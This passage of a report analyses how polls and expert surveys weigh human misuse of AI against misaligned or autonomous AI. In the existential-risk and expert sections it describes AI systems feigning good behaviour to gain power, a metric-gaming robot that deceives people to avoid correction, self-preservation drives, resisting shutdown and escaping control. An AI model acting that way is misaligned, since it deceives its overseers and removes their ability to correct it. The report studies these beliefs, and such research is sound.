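Polls about "humanity" might therefore find more concern than polls about the respondent's own safety. The word's effect on the choice between misuse and autonomous AI is less clear, because Quinnipiac used it in both answers. It might favour the answer about autonomous AI, since most criminals want money and would gain little from ending humanity. The CBS question was about harm to "people", a word that fits ordinary crime better. Since misuse appears to have led in both polls, its lead probably doesn't depend entirely on either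 word.

Extinction would take much more to bring about than lesser harms, which may be why far fewer people in the October poll saw a high risk of it than of hacking. The word "extinction" could also shift some people's attention from misuse to rogue AI, because a terrorist group might want to kill thousands of people, but few groups want to kill everyone, including their own members. None of these polls tested this by randomly assigning people to answer the same question about either a smaller or a larger harm.

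People who agree that AI will cause extinction don't necessarily fear rogue AI. In the AIMS survey, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These add up to 105%, so at least 5% of respondents agreed with both. Some of them may have expected people to destroy humanity with AI that remained under human control. Others may have tended to agree with whatever statement they read.

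### Worry and likelihood

People can rank the same threats differently when asked how worried they are than when asked how likely each threat is. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Of the respondents, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. Perhaps some religious people expect such an end without dreading it.

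Almost as many people thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity (44%) as were concerned about it (46%). But AI ranked fifth of the nine causes by concern and near the bottom by likelihood.

YouGov didn't randomise these questions, but the same sample answered both, so this is better evidence than a comparison of two polls. It doesn't show whether asking about worry rather than likelihood changes the gap between misuse and rogue AI, because the question didn't separate those two causes. The best evidence on that is still the German survey, in which criminal misuse had a much larger lead over loss of control on likelihood than on risk.

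News reports sometimes present answers about likelihood as answers about fear. According to Landymore, 17% of Americans in the Politico poll were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's headline describes most Americans as "terrified", but the poll asked about the chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and a person can see a moderate chance of disaster yet hardly ever think about it. Anadolu Agency's headline for what appears to be the same poll, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is much closer to the question.

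### What people hear before the question

Earlier questions in a survey can affect how people answer later ones. An earlier warning of "profound risks" didn't seem to have this effect on YouGov's question about AI and extinction, which YouGov repeated without the warning in April 2023.

In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, compared with 18% and 28% in the second. These figures add up to 46% in each poll, and given sampling error, the true totals probably differ by no more than about 3 points.

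This is reassuring, but it isn't a clean test of question order, because YouGov changed several things at once. The second poll listed other possible causes and first asked about the end of humanity from any cause. People who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity also didn't have to say how concerned they were. Removing the warning might have lowered concern while the earlier questions about extinction raised it by a similar amount. Ruling that out would require randomly assigned groups that differed only in the order of the questions.

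The AIMS researchers repeated YouGov's question between May and July 2023 and found 5.5 points more concern than either YouGov poll. Their survey had 111 questions, many about AI with a mind, and defined robots and AIs as "intelligent entities". That context might have raised concern, but so might the later date or the different way of recruiting people.

Naming a cause may itself raise concern. Before YouGov's second poll mentioned any cause, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Anyone worried about nuclear extinction is worried about extinction, so the second figure shouldn't be higher if people's opinions are fixed. More plausibly, many people hadn't thought of nuclear war until YouGov mentioned it.

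A poll that names only one danger, such as rogue AI or criminals using AI, might raise concern about that danger. Quinnipiac's forced-choice question avoids this imbalance by naming both, but the order of the answers could still affect the result. Pollsters can address this by reversing the order for a random half of the sample.

### Dangers that fit neither answer

Some survey questions can't be classified as being about either human misuse or autonomous AI. Suppose a pollster asks whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Someone who agrees might be thinking of an engineer's careless mistake, an AI agent that overloads a power grid, or a system that unexpectedly escapes from its makers. Only the last is clearly autonomous AI harm. A journalist who counted everyone who agreed as afraid of rogue AI would include people who are worried about bad engineering instead.

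An answer about accidents might also draw people away from both options in a forced choice, since mistakes and false information were the most common complaint in Civiqs's open-ended survey. If Quinnipiac had offered "AI making a terrible mistake" as a third answer, it might have drawn more people from the answer about agents than from the one about human use, since the mistake and agent answers both involve an AI system doing something nobody wanted. This is a guess, because none of the polls in the table offered such an answer.

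### Experiments with texts, pictures and definitions

Just being reminded of frightening films doesn't seem to turn people against AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the effects of texts and pictures on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One randomly assigned group read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements, and a fourth read neither.

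Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. Participants saw the virtual assistants Siri and Alexa, two real household robots, menacing film AIs such as the Terminator, or no picture. They then rated their support for developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

Those who read only the hopeful text averaged 2.59, those who read only the frightening text averaged 2.41, and those who read no text averaged 2.50. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant but small, and neither differed significantly from the group that read no text. The pictures alone had no detectable effect.

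The pictures did seem to matter in combination with the texts. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the frightening text and saw the film AIs, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful text and saw Siri and Alexa. This 0.48-point gap probably exaggerates the effect, because the highest and lowest of the experiment's 16 groups of about 120 people each would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if the texts and pictures did nothing. Still, it would be surprising if chance alone had put the two groups with the best-matched texts and pictures at the extremes.

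The result is only weak evidence against the theory that science fiction explains the fear of rogue AI. Most adults already knew about killer robots, so they may have learned nothing new from a picture of one, and it could hardly reproduce the effect of decades of films. The experiment also didn't measure whom people blamed or feared. The frightening text doesn't specify who would end humanity, so someone who became less supportive of AI after reading it could have been thinking of dictators.

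All participants had also read, in a definition of AI, that people sometimes describe it as computers "being able to think for themselves". This might have made them think of autonomous machines, whichever text or picture they saw afterwards.

Other definitions could push people the other way. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people explained what they thought AI was, then read one of five definitions. All five described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. The two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as something sentient or conscious. One of these denied that AI has awareness, but the other didn't mention it.

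Everyone in the pilot read a definition, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. Only 21% of participants thought their understanding had changed. FrameWorks Institute also didn't ask about catastrophes, and its later experiments were about bias in AI. But the pilot suggests that a pollster could influence answers to a question about misuse and rogue AI by changing the definition of AI that comes before it, without rewording the question. People who have just read that AI finds patterns in data might be more likely to choose human misuse than people who have just read that it thinks for itself.

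### Which messages people find compelling

A message test from October 2025 produced a ranking that resembles misuse's lead in the polls. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and tested them on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18.

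Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. The weapons theme suggests misuse, because somebody has to decide to use the weapons, and existential risk is the theme closest to rogue AI.

But a message can be uncompelling for reasons unrelated to who or what causes the disaster. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything in their own lives. Both reasons would also apply to a message about terrorists wiping out humanity. The researchers also suspect that security concerns at the time of the test made the messages about weapons more compelling. Because respondents could only compare messages, the test doesn't show whether the winning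 ones would move anyone to act.

With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a whole theme's average score. This happened with mental health, where a message about AI being "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality scored very badly. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, because people picked the other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Existential risk might have ranked higher with different messages, too. It did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

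### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments varied only the culprit. An experiment that did would describe the same disaster to everyone, such as a cyberattack within the next ten years that shuts down hospitals across the country and kills 10,000 people. A random half of the participants would read that criminals used AI to carry out the attack, and the rest would read that an AI system carried it out without anyone ordering or wanting it. Everyone would then rate how likely such an attack was and, separately, how worried they were about it. Because the rest of the description would be identical, any difference beyond chance would come from the culprit. Engagious's revised focus group script couldn't isolate this effect because it changed several things at once.

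The experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the halves. The researchers could also vary the number of deaths at random, from ten to most of humanity. If people considered misuse more likely only when the disaster was small, thoughts of ordinary crime would probably explain much of its lead in the polls. If misuse led by as much when most of humanity died, that explanation would fail. Detecting a 5-point change in the lead between two sizes of disaster would take about four times as many people, or roughly 12,500.

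A separate sample of people who hadn't read about any attack could answer Quinnipiac's original question. Randomly assigned groups would read "AI models" instead of "autonomous AI agents", or see the two answers in reverse order. Half of the sample could also answer that both dangers concerned them equally. If a large share of them chose that answer, many of the people counted in Quinnipiac's 52% and 33% probably had no strong view about which danger was worse.

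## How experts weigh misuse against misalignment

Experts disagree about whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger, and survey results depend heavily on which experts take part. AI researchers in general and national security specialists point to misuse more often. People who work on preventing human extinction put more weight on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Even so, when some of them said in February 2026 where extra effort should go, their first choice was stopping people from seizing power with AI.

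The questions also differ. Researchers have asked experts about their main worry, threats to the United States, the chance of a catastrophe and the best use of extra effort. The same expert could reasonably answer "misuse" to one of these questions and "misalignment" to another.

### What AI researchers worry about most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) of University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. Between June 20 and July 22, 2024, 3,718 of them answered "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About a quarter of respondents worked in the United States, so the sample is much less American than those of most public polls.

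The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. No single worry dominated. The table shows the four most common categories and three others relevant to this section.

| Main worry | Share of answers | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Criminals or members of the public using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
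| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |

"Misuse" here includes more than deliberate harm. A doctor who carelessly followed a chatbot's mistaken advice on a dose would count. But the team's example of a "misuse" answer mentions a powerful tool in "the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Few of the researchers who worried about misuse described a specific case, so it was often unclear who would do the harm or whether they would mean to. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, discusses this problem in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

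The share of researchers who worried most about deliberate harm was at least 10.6% and could have been around 20%. At most 7.4% worried most about alignment or existential risk, and the true share is lower if some answers fell into both categories. Malicious use leads by at least 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

Malicious use also ranked ahead of autonomous AI in Civiqs's open-ended survey of Americans, but the two surveys used different questions and categories. A proper comparison requires asking experts and the public the same questions, as in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

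O'Donovan and colleagues cite the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety specialists' emphasis on it. Few researchers did name it as their main worry, but that figure leaves out the 4% who named alignment and control, some of whom may have had the same disaster in mind.

The question also wasn't about catastrophes. More researchers worried about hype than about alignment, but that doesn't mean they expect hype to cause more deaths than rogue AI.

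About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most mental work, is inevitable. They were more likely than the doubters to worry about existential risk or alignment, and less likely to name hype as a concern (2% compared with 10%).

### Why few name extinction but many think it possible

Another survey of the same profession seems to contradict these results. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 2,778 respondents, surveyed in 2023, had all published in leading AI journals or conferences.

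The two surveys are compatible because people don't always worry most about the worst outcome they consider possible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. In Grace's survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

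Question format affects researchers' answers as much as the public's. In the 2023 survey, more than half of the researchers thought AI increasing misinformation warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When O'Donovan's team let researchers name only one worry, 8.8% named misinformation. A danger that many researchers take seriously may therefore be the top worry of only a few, and this presumably applies to rogue AI too.

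The extinction forecasts, like Quinnipiac's question about human survival, cover both misuse and rogue AI. One question in the 2023 survey was about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed, which said researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Because AI is the grammatical subject, readers would naturally imagine a machine acting alone.

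O'Donovan and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that the survey treated AI researchers as if their expertise allowed them to predict the future. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone good at forecasting wars or terrorism. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages, but a weaker reason to dismiss the survey as evidence of what researchers believe, which is how this report uses it.

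The group behind the survey repeated it in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", a description that fits either misuse or misalignment.

Opinion may have moved again since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That suggests more alarm than O'Donovan's team found in 2024, when only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. But the two surveys asked different questions, and a slowdown could reduce the danger from either misuse or misalignment.

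### Whether AI is a tool or an agent

AI experts seem to disagree about misalignment largely because they see AI in two different ways. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, while the other expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent with its own drives and thought people might not be able to control it.

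Experts in the survey didn't have to choose between misuse and misalignment. Misuse looks like the main danger in the first picture, but misalignment could play a larger role in the second.

Experts rated their agreement with each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The averages differed by profession:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
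| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three groups were fairly close on whether advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. They were much further apart on whether people could switch off an AI that misbehaved, with a gap of 1.64 points between safety researchers and academics. An academic might therefore accept that AI could resist being shut down but still expect people to succeed in shutting it down. Someone with that view would worry most about a person who doesn't want to shut the AI down.

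Many experts knew little about the arguments for worrying about misalignment. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may have made people more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to look them up.

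Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Their averages could easily differ from the whole field's, though probably not by enough to remove the gap over the off switch.

### National security specialists

In a survey of American national security professionals, 72% ranked adversarial misuse of AI, such as the creation of biological or cyber weapons, among the top three AI threats to the country. It ranked first among the threats listed (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). The institute, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The 111 respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About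 Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In the same survey, 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way for people to regain it. Most respondents don't work on AI safety.

These percentages come from different questions, the first about a threat's importance and the second about whether something would happen, so the 39-point difference between them doesn't measure how far misuse leads. At least 5% of the sample must have given both answers (72 + 33 − 100), and the real overlap is probably much larger. Respondents who ranked misuse in the top three also had two places left for other threats.

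The first question may have favoured misuse because it was about threats to national security, a field in which people spend their careers studying what enemies might do. The word "adversarial" may have had the same effect. A retired admiral who thinks that an American AI system will escape control might see that as a terrible accident rather than the kind of threat the question was about.

Someone can also expect AI to escape human control without expecting it to kill many people. A program that spread across the internet and couldn't be deleted would be beyond human control even if it did little damage. When the institute asked about a catastrophe that would kill at least 10 million people, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause one by 2050. That question covered both misuse and autonomous AI.

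The results may already be out of date. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said that the recent incidents in which AI companies lost control of advanced models all happened after the survey closed and would have influenced the results. She didn't say in which direction, but such incidents are unlikely to make loss of control seem less probable.

Smaller groups answered extra questions about their own fields, and their fears varied with the weapon:

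- **Biological and chemical weapons:** Of 25 specialists, 70% expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons development within three years. This is a fear of misuse.
- **Cyberattacks:** Of 42 specialists, 57% expected AI to shift the near-term balance in favour of attackers. This is mainly a fear of misuse too, although an attacker could be an AI agent that nobody sent.
- **Nuclear weapons:** A group of 42 specialists picked their top three risks. Of these specialists, 62% chose mistaken or ambiguous advice from AI, and the same share chose people trusting a machine too readily when they have little time. Both are accidents.

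The percentages are rough because the groups are small, with a margin of error of about 18 points for the 25 weapons specialists. The contrast still makes sense, because a terrorist may be able to make a virus but can hardly build a nuclear arsenal, and the people who already have such weapons worry more about firing them by mistake.

More than a third of the respondents called one structural cause, the lack of international norms for military AI, "extremely concerning". Nobody gave that rating to any other risk in the question.

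Foreign policy experts seem to worry more about companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 350 experts, whose top concerns included job disruption, the erosion of democracy and regulatory capture, by which they meant AI companies gaining power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them. Almost 70% expected the leading AI companies to be the most powerful non-state organisations by 2035. A company that lobbies against regulation isn't misusing AI, but the most extreme form of corporate power over governments would be an AI-enabled human takeover.

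### MIT's ranking of 24 risks

The most detailed comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other experts' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

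For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show what they expected over the next five years. They did this first assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

One of the 24 risks was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", the study's term for misalignment. It did not rank in the top five by average severity. Experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 9% with new precautions, 8 points lower than without them, so their estimate without precautions must have been about 17%.

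| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

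Misuse again ranks higher, with weapons and cyberattacks above misalignment on every measure in the table, but their estimated chances of causing a catastrophe differ by only about 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the experts' estimates are too uncertain for us to be confident about which danger is more likely to cause one.

The average severity scores understate how seriously experts took misalignment as a possible catastrophe. False information had a higher average score than misalignment, but experts thought it distinctly less likely to end in catastrophe. They may have been nearly sure that false information would do substantial harm, while thinking that misalignment could do very little or a great deal. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better measure of disaster risk than the ranking by average severity.

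The top risk in the table, "dangerous capabilities", also cannot be assigned to either misuse or misalignment. It covers AI with skills such as deception, hacking and designing weapons. Saeri and colleagues explain that the resulting harm could come from malicious people, a misaligned system or an unintended failure. An expert who thought a misaligned system would kill people with a virus could have had that disaster in mind when rating both dangerous capabilities and misalignment.

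The definition of a catastrophe may also have favoured the misuse category. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives three examples: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to society, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Criminals with good hacking tools might do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. That would count as a catastrophe, just as human extinction would, so the study can't show which danger experts consider more likely to cause the worst outcomes.

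Experts rated the severity of risks only in their own areas of expertise, and between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The group that rated weapons was therefore not identical to the group that rated misalignment. If specialists tend to overrate the danger they study, every figure in the table is too high, possibly by different amounts.

A separate question avoids this problem because all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Misalignment was again outside the top five. Two of those five are misuse by definition, so the experts as a group leaned towards misuse. However, nearly three quarters of them did not pick even the leading risk.

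Experts estimated that precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and by about 47% for misalignment. They apparently didn't regard misalignment as a hopeless problem or misuse as an easy one. However, each expert had to imagine the precautions, and they may have imagined very different ones.

The panel wasn't a random sample of AI experts. Some members nominated themselves, and only 20% of those invited through trackable channels completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. That would raise the figures for all the risks but wouldn't necessarily change their order.

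### How existential risk researchers divide the blame

The most direct survey on what would cause an AI disaster covered specialists in existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. In 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent the survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% of the probability among five scenarios and "other".

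This removes a problem that affects nearly all the other surveys. Respondents didn't have to weigh a common harm against a rare one, because every scenario ended in a disaster of the same general size. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the scenarios in plain terms:

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI quickly becomes far more capable than humans and acts on goals nobody has tested | AI |
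| Influence-seeking | AI systems behave well in order to gain power, then turn to their real goals during a crisis | AI |
| Chasing the wrong measure | AI systems improve the figures people track while the things people care about get worse | AI |
| War | Countries fight each other because of AI, for example because it weakens nuclear deterrence | Humans |
| Misuse | Terrorists build a superweapon with AI, or a dictatorship uses it to stay in power forever | Humans |

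Astral Codex Ten illustrates the third and least familiar scenario with a robot policeman programmed to lower the crime rate. The robot makes it as hard as possible for people to report crimes, so the recorded rate falls. It then deceives everyone so that they don't correct the flaw. If AI systems ran most of society this way, the reports would look excellent while everything fell apart.

The five scenarios had similar median probabilities, between 10% and 12.5%, while "other" had a median of 20%. From these figures alone, experts might seem no more worried about AI's own behaviour than about misuse.

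However, AI is the main driver in three of the five scenarios, and the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50%. There is no published median for war and misuse combined, and adding their separate medians wouldn't give one, because the respondent in the middle on one scenario may be far from the middle on the other.

Averages do add up, and they allow a fair comparison. "Other" had an average of 25%, which leaves 75% for the five scenarios. Each of them had a published average of between 15% and 18%, so all five must have been close to 15%. The probabilities then divide roughly as follows:

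- **AI-driven scenarios:** 3 × 15% = 45%
- **War and misuse:** 2 × 15% = 30%
- **Other:** 25%

On these figures, the specialists considered an AI-driven catastrophe about one and a half times as likely as one caused by war or misuse, and three times as likely as one caused by misuse alone. AI researchers at large and national security professionals ranked the causes in the opposite order. The specialists were still far from agreeing that AI itself would be to blame, since they assigned over half of the probability to war, misuse and "other".

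Some of the lead may come from how the survey divided up the possibilities. Three of the six options were AI-driven, and the median respondent gave them 50%, the same share they would get if all six were equally likely. The misuse scenario combined terrorists, dictators and, in Astral Codex Ten's account, billionaires who become a permanent ruling class. If the survey had listed these separately, misuse might well have received more in total.

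The averages look alike because strong opinions cancelled each other out, not because respondents spread their answers evenly. 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Even within this small field, people in government and policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while people in technical work gave more to alignment failures. Astral Codex Ten estimates the difference at about 10% compared with 15%. As in the security survey, experts tended to expect disaster from the risks they already focused on.

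The respondents had also chosen to work on making AI safe, many of them presumably because they already feared misalignment. The survey predates ChatGPT, the arms race among AI companies that followed, and the first AI agents to break into computers without being told to. Views were already changing in 2020, when 69% of the respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field.

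### Where extra effort should go

A more recent survey suggests that people working on existential risk now see AI-enabled human takeover as the neglected danger. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed attendees, whom they describe as leaders and key thinkers in the field, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Attendees rated whether the field should put less or more effort into each danger, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

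Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more or much more effort on the danger of AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Its average score was +0.78, the highest of any danger. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less effort.

The negative score is weak evidence because it is so close to zero. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the margin of error would be about 0.26, so the score could be due to chance. The average also combines opposing views. Attendees who gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. If some attendees now expect AGI sooner than they did in February, the average could have become positive.

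The question was about the value of one more person or dollar, which depends on how many people already work on each problem. The answers therefore don't show that these people think a human takeover is more likely. Suppose that misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and 1,000 people work on preventing it, while human takeover has a 10% chance and only 50 people work on it. Suppose also that doubling the number of people working on either risk reduces it by a tenth.

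Adding fifty people to the team working on human takeover would double its size and cut the risk of takeover from 10% to 9%. Adding them to the misalignment team instead would enlarge it by only 5% and cut that risk from 20% to about 19.85%. The recruits would therefore reduce risk nearly seven times as much by working on human takeover, even though it is half as likely as misalignment.

Some attendees reasoned this way. One wrote that all the dangers deserved much more support and that the ratings reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably handle it, but thought somebody else would have to guard against authoritarian rule because those agencies were a likely source of it. These answers don't imply that bioterrorism is unlikely.

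The attendees' median estimate for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. But the question didn't divide that risk among misaligned AI, human takeover and other causes, so the survey can't be used to update the 2020 figures.

One critic argued that the organisers had created an echo chamber by inviting people partly for their shared ideas and then recommending memos by prominent members of the group, some of which promoted work on human takeover. The critic said a survey of the same people was bound to reflect those memos, and estimated that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

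The critic also thought the question was confusing. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more effort on one danger means less on another. Others may have wanted the whole field to grow and voted for more effort on nearly everything. An attendee who assumed a fixed budget could give misaligned AI a negative score while still considering it the greatest danger.

An organiser agreed that the attendees were a selected group, given the event's purpose, and that some had read the memos before answering. But the organiser said that the memos had soon been ranked by attendees' votes, and that those on the risks of AI that obeys its users were popular on their own merits. The organiser added that many attendees would have thought about the question long before the event, and that many had probably completed the survey before reading much.

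The reply reasonably answers the suggestion that the memos produced the result, although the organiser admitted to lacking full data on who had read what. It doesn't answer the complaint about who was invited. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that the summit's core group doesn't represent, including academic machine learning and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about half of them had been decently represented. The +0.78 is therefore good evidence of what one influential part of the field prioritises, but much weaker evidence of what existential risk researchers as a whole would choose.

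## The same questions put to experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 1,100 people from their survey of the German public with a mostly German sample of 119 academic AI experts who rated the same statements. Both groups thought criminal misuse of AI was more likely than loss of control, but the gap between the two ratings was more than twice as large among the experts.

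Because experts and the public rated the same statements, comparing their answers is more informative than comparing unrelated surveys, such as O'Donovan's of AI researchers and Civiqs's of Americans.

### Likelihood and risk in the German study

Like the public, each expert rated 15 of the 71 statements, and the scores again run from −100 to +100.

| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
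|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 | 23.3 | 39.3 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |

Of all 71 statements, experts rated misuse by criminals the most likely and the destruction of humanity the least likely. If the six possible answers are evenly spaced, at least three quarters of the experts who rated misuse must have chosen the highest, "will happen". The next answer is worth 40 points less, so the average would have been below 90.5 if more than 24% had chosen anything lower. By similar reasoning, at most a fifth of those who rated the destruction of humanity leaned towards expecting it within ten years.

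Subtracting each of the other three scores from the score for misuse gives the following gaps:

| Misuse compared with | Likelihood gap: experts | Likelihood gap: public | Risk gap: experts | Risk gap: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | 114.7 | 49.6 | 33.9 | 11.2 |
| AI seeing humans as a threat | 137.2 | 79.3 | 54.5 | 29.1 |
| AI destroying humanity | 166.5 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 26.1 |

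The gap is larger among experts than among the public in every row, on both likelihood and risk. The gap in likelihood between misuse and loss of control is 65 points larger among experts. About two thirds of that difference comes from experts rating loss of control less likely than the public did, and the rest from experts rating misuse more likely.

On average, experts rated the 71 statements as more likely than the public did (25.2 vs. 12.7) and less risky (19.3 vs. 34.7). Their low likelihood score for loss of control and their high risk score for misuse are exceptions to this pattern.

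Experts used more of the likelihood scale than the public, but that doesn't fully explain why their gap between misuse and loss of control was larger. The gap covered 69% of the range of the experts' average scores, compared with 43% for the public.

Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so chance affects their results more than the public's. If their answers varied about as much as experts' answers did overall, the margin of error on their likelihood gap is about 37 points. The two groups' likelihood gaps differ by 65 points, with a margin of about 39, so experts very probably see a bigger difference in likelihood than the public does. Their risk gaps differ by only 23 points, with a margin of about 36, so that difference could easily be chance.

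Many experts may have marked "will happen" because they knew that criminals were already misusing AI. So the gap in their ratings, like the gap in the public's, doesn't show that they consider misuse a more likely cause of a catastrophe.

### Who the experts were

Brauner and colleagues first invited their own academic contacts, including partners in joint projects and funding proposals. They also invited people who had recently published or presented work on AI. In total they contacted about 450 researchers worldwide and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 139 people who started the survey, the team excluded 20, for reasons such as having too little experience or answering too quickly.

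The 119 AI experts were a convenience sample, not a random one. Of these, 77 came from Germany and 10 from the Netherlands. They had a median of five years' experience in the field and five academic publications. Sixty-two described themselves as "well-informed" or as having only basic knowledge, and 57 as experts or recognised authorities.

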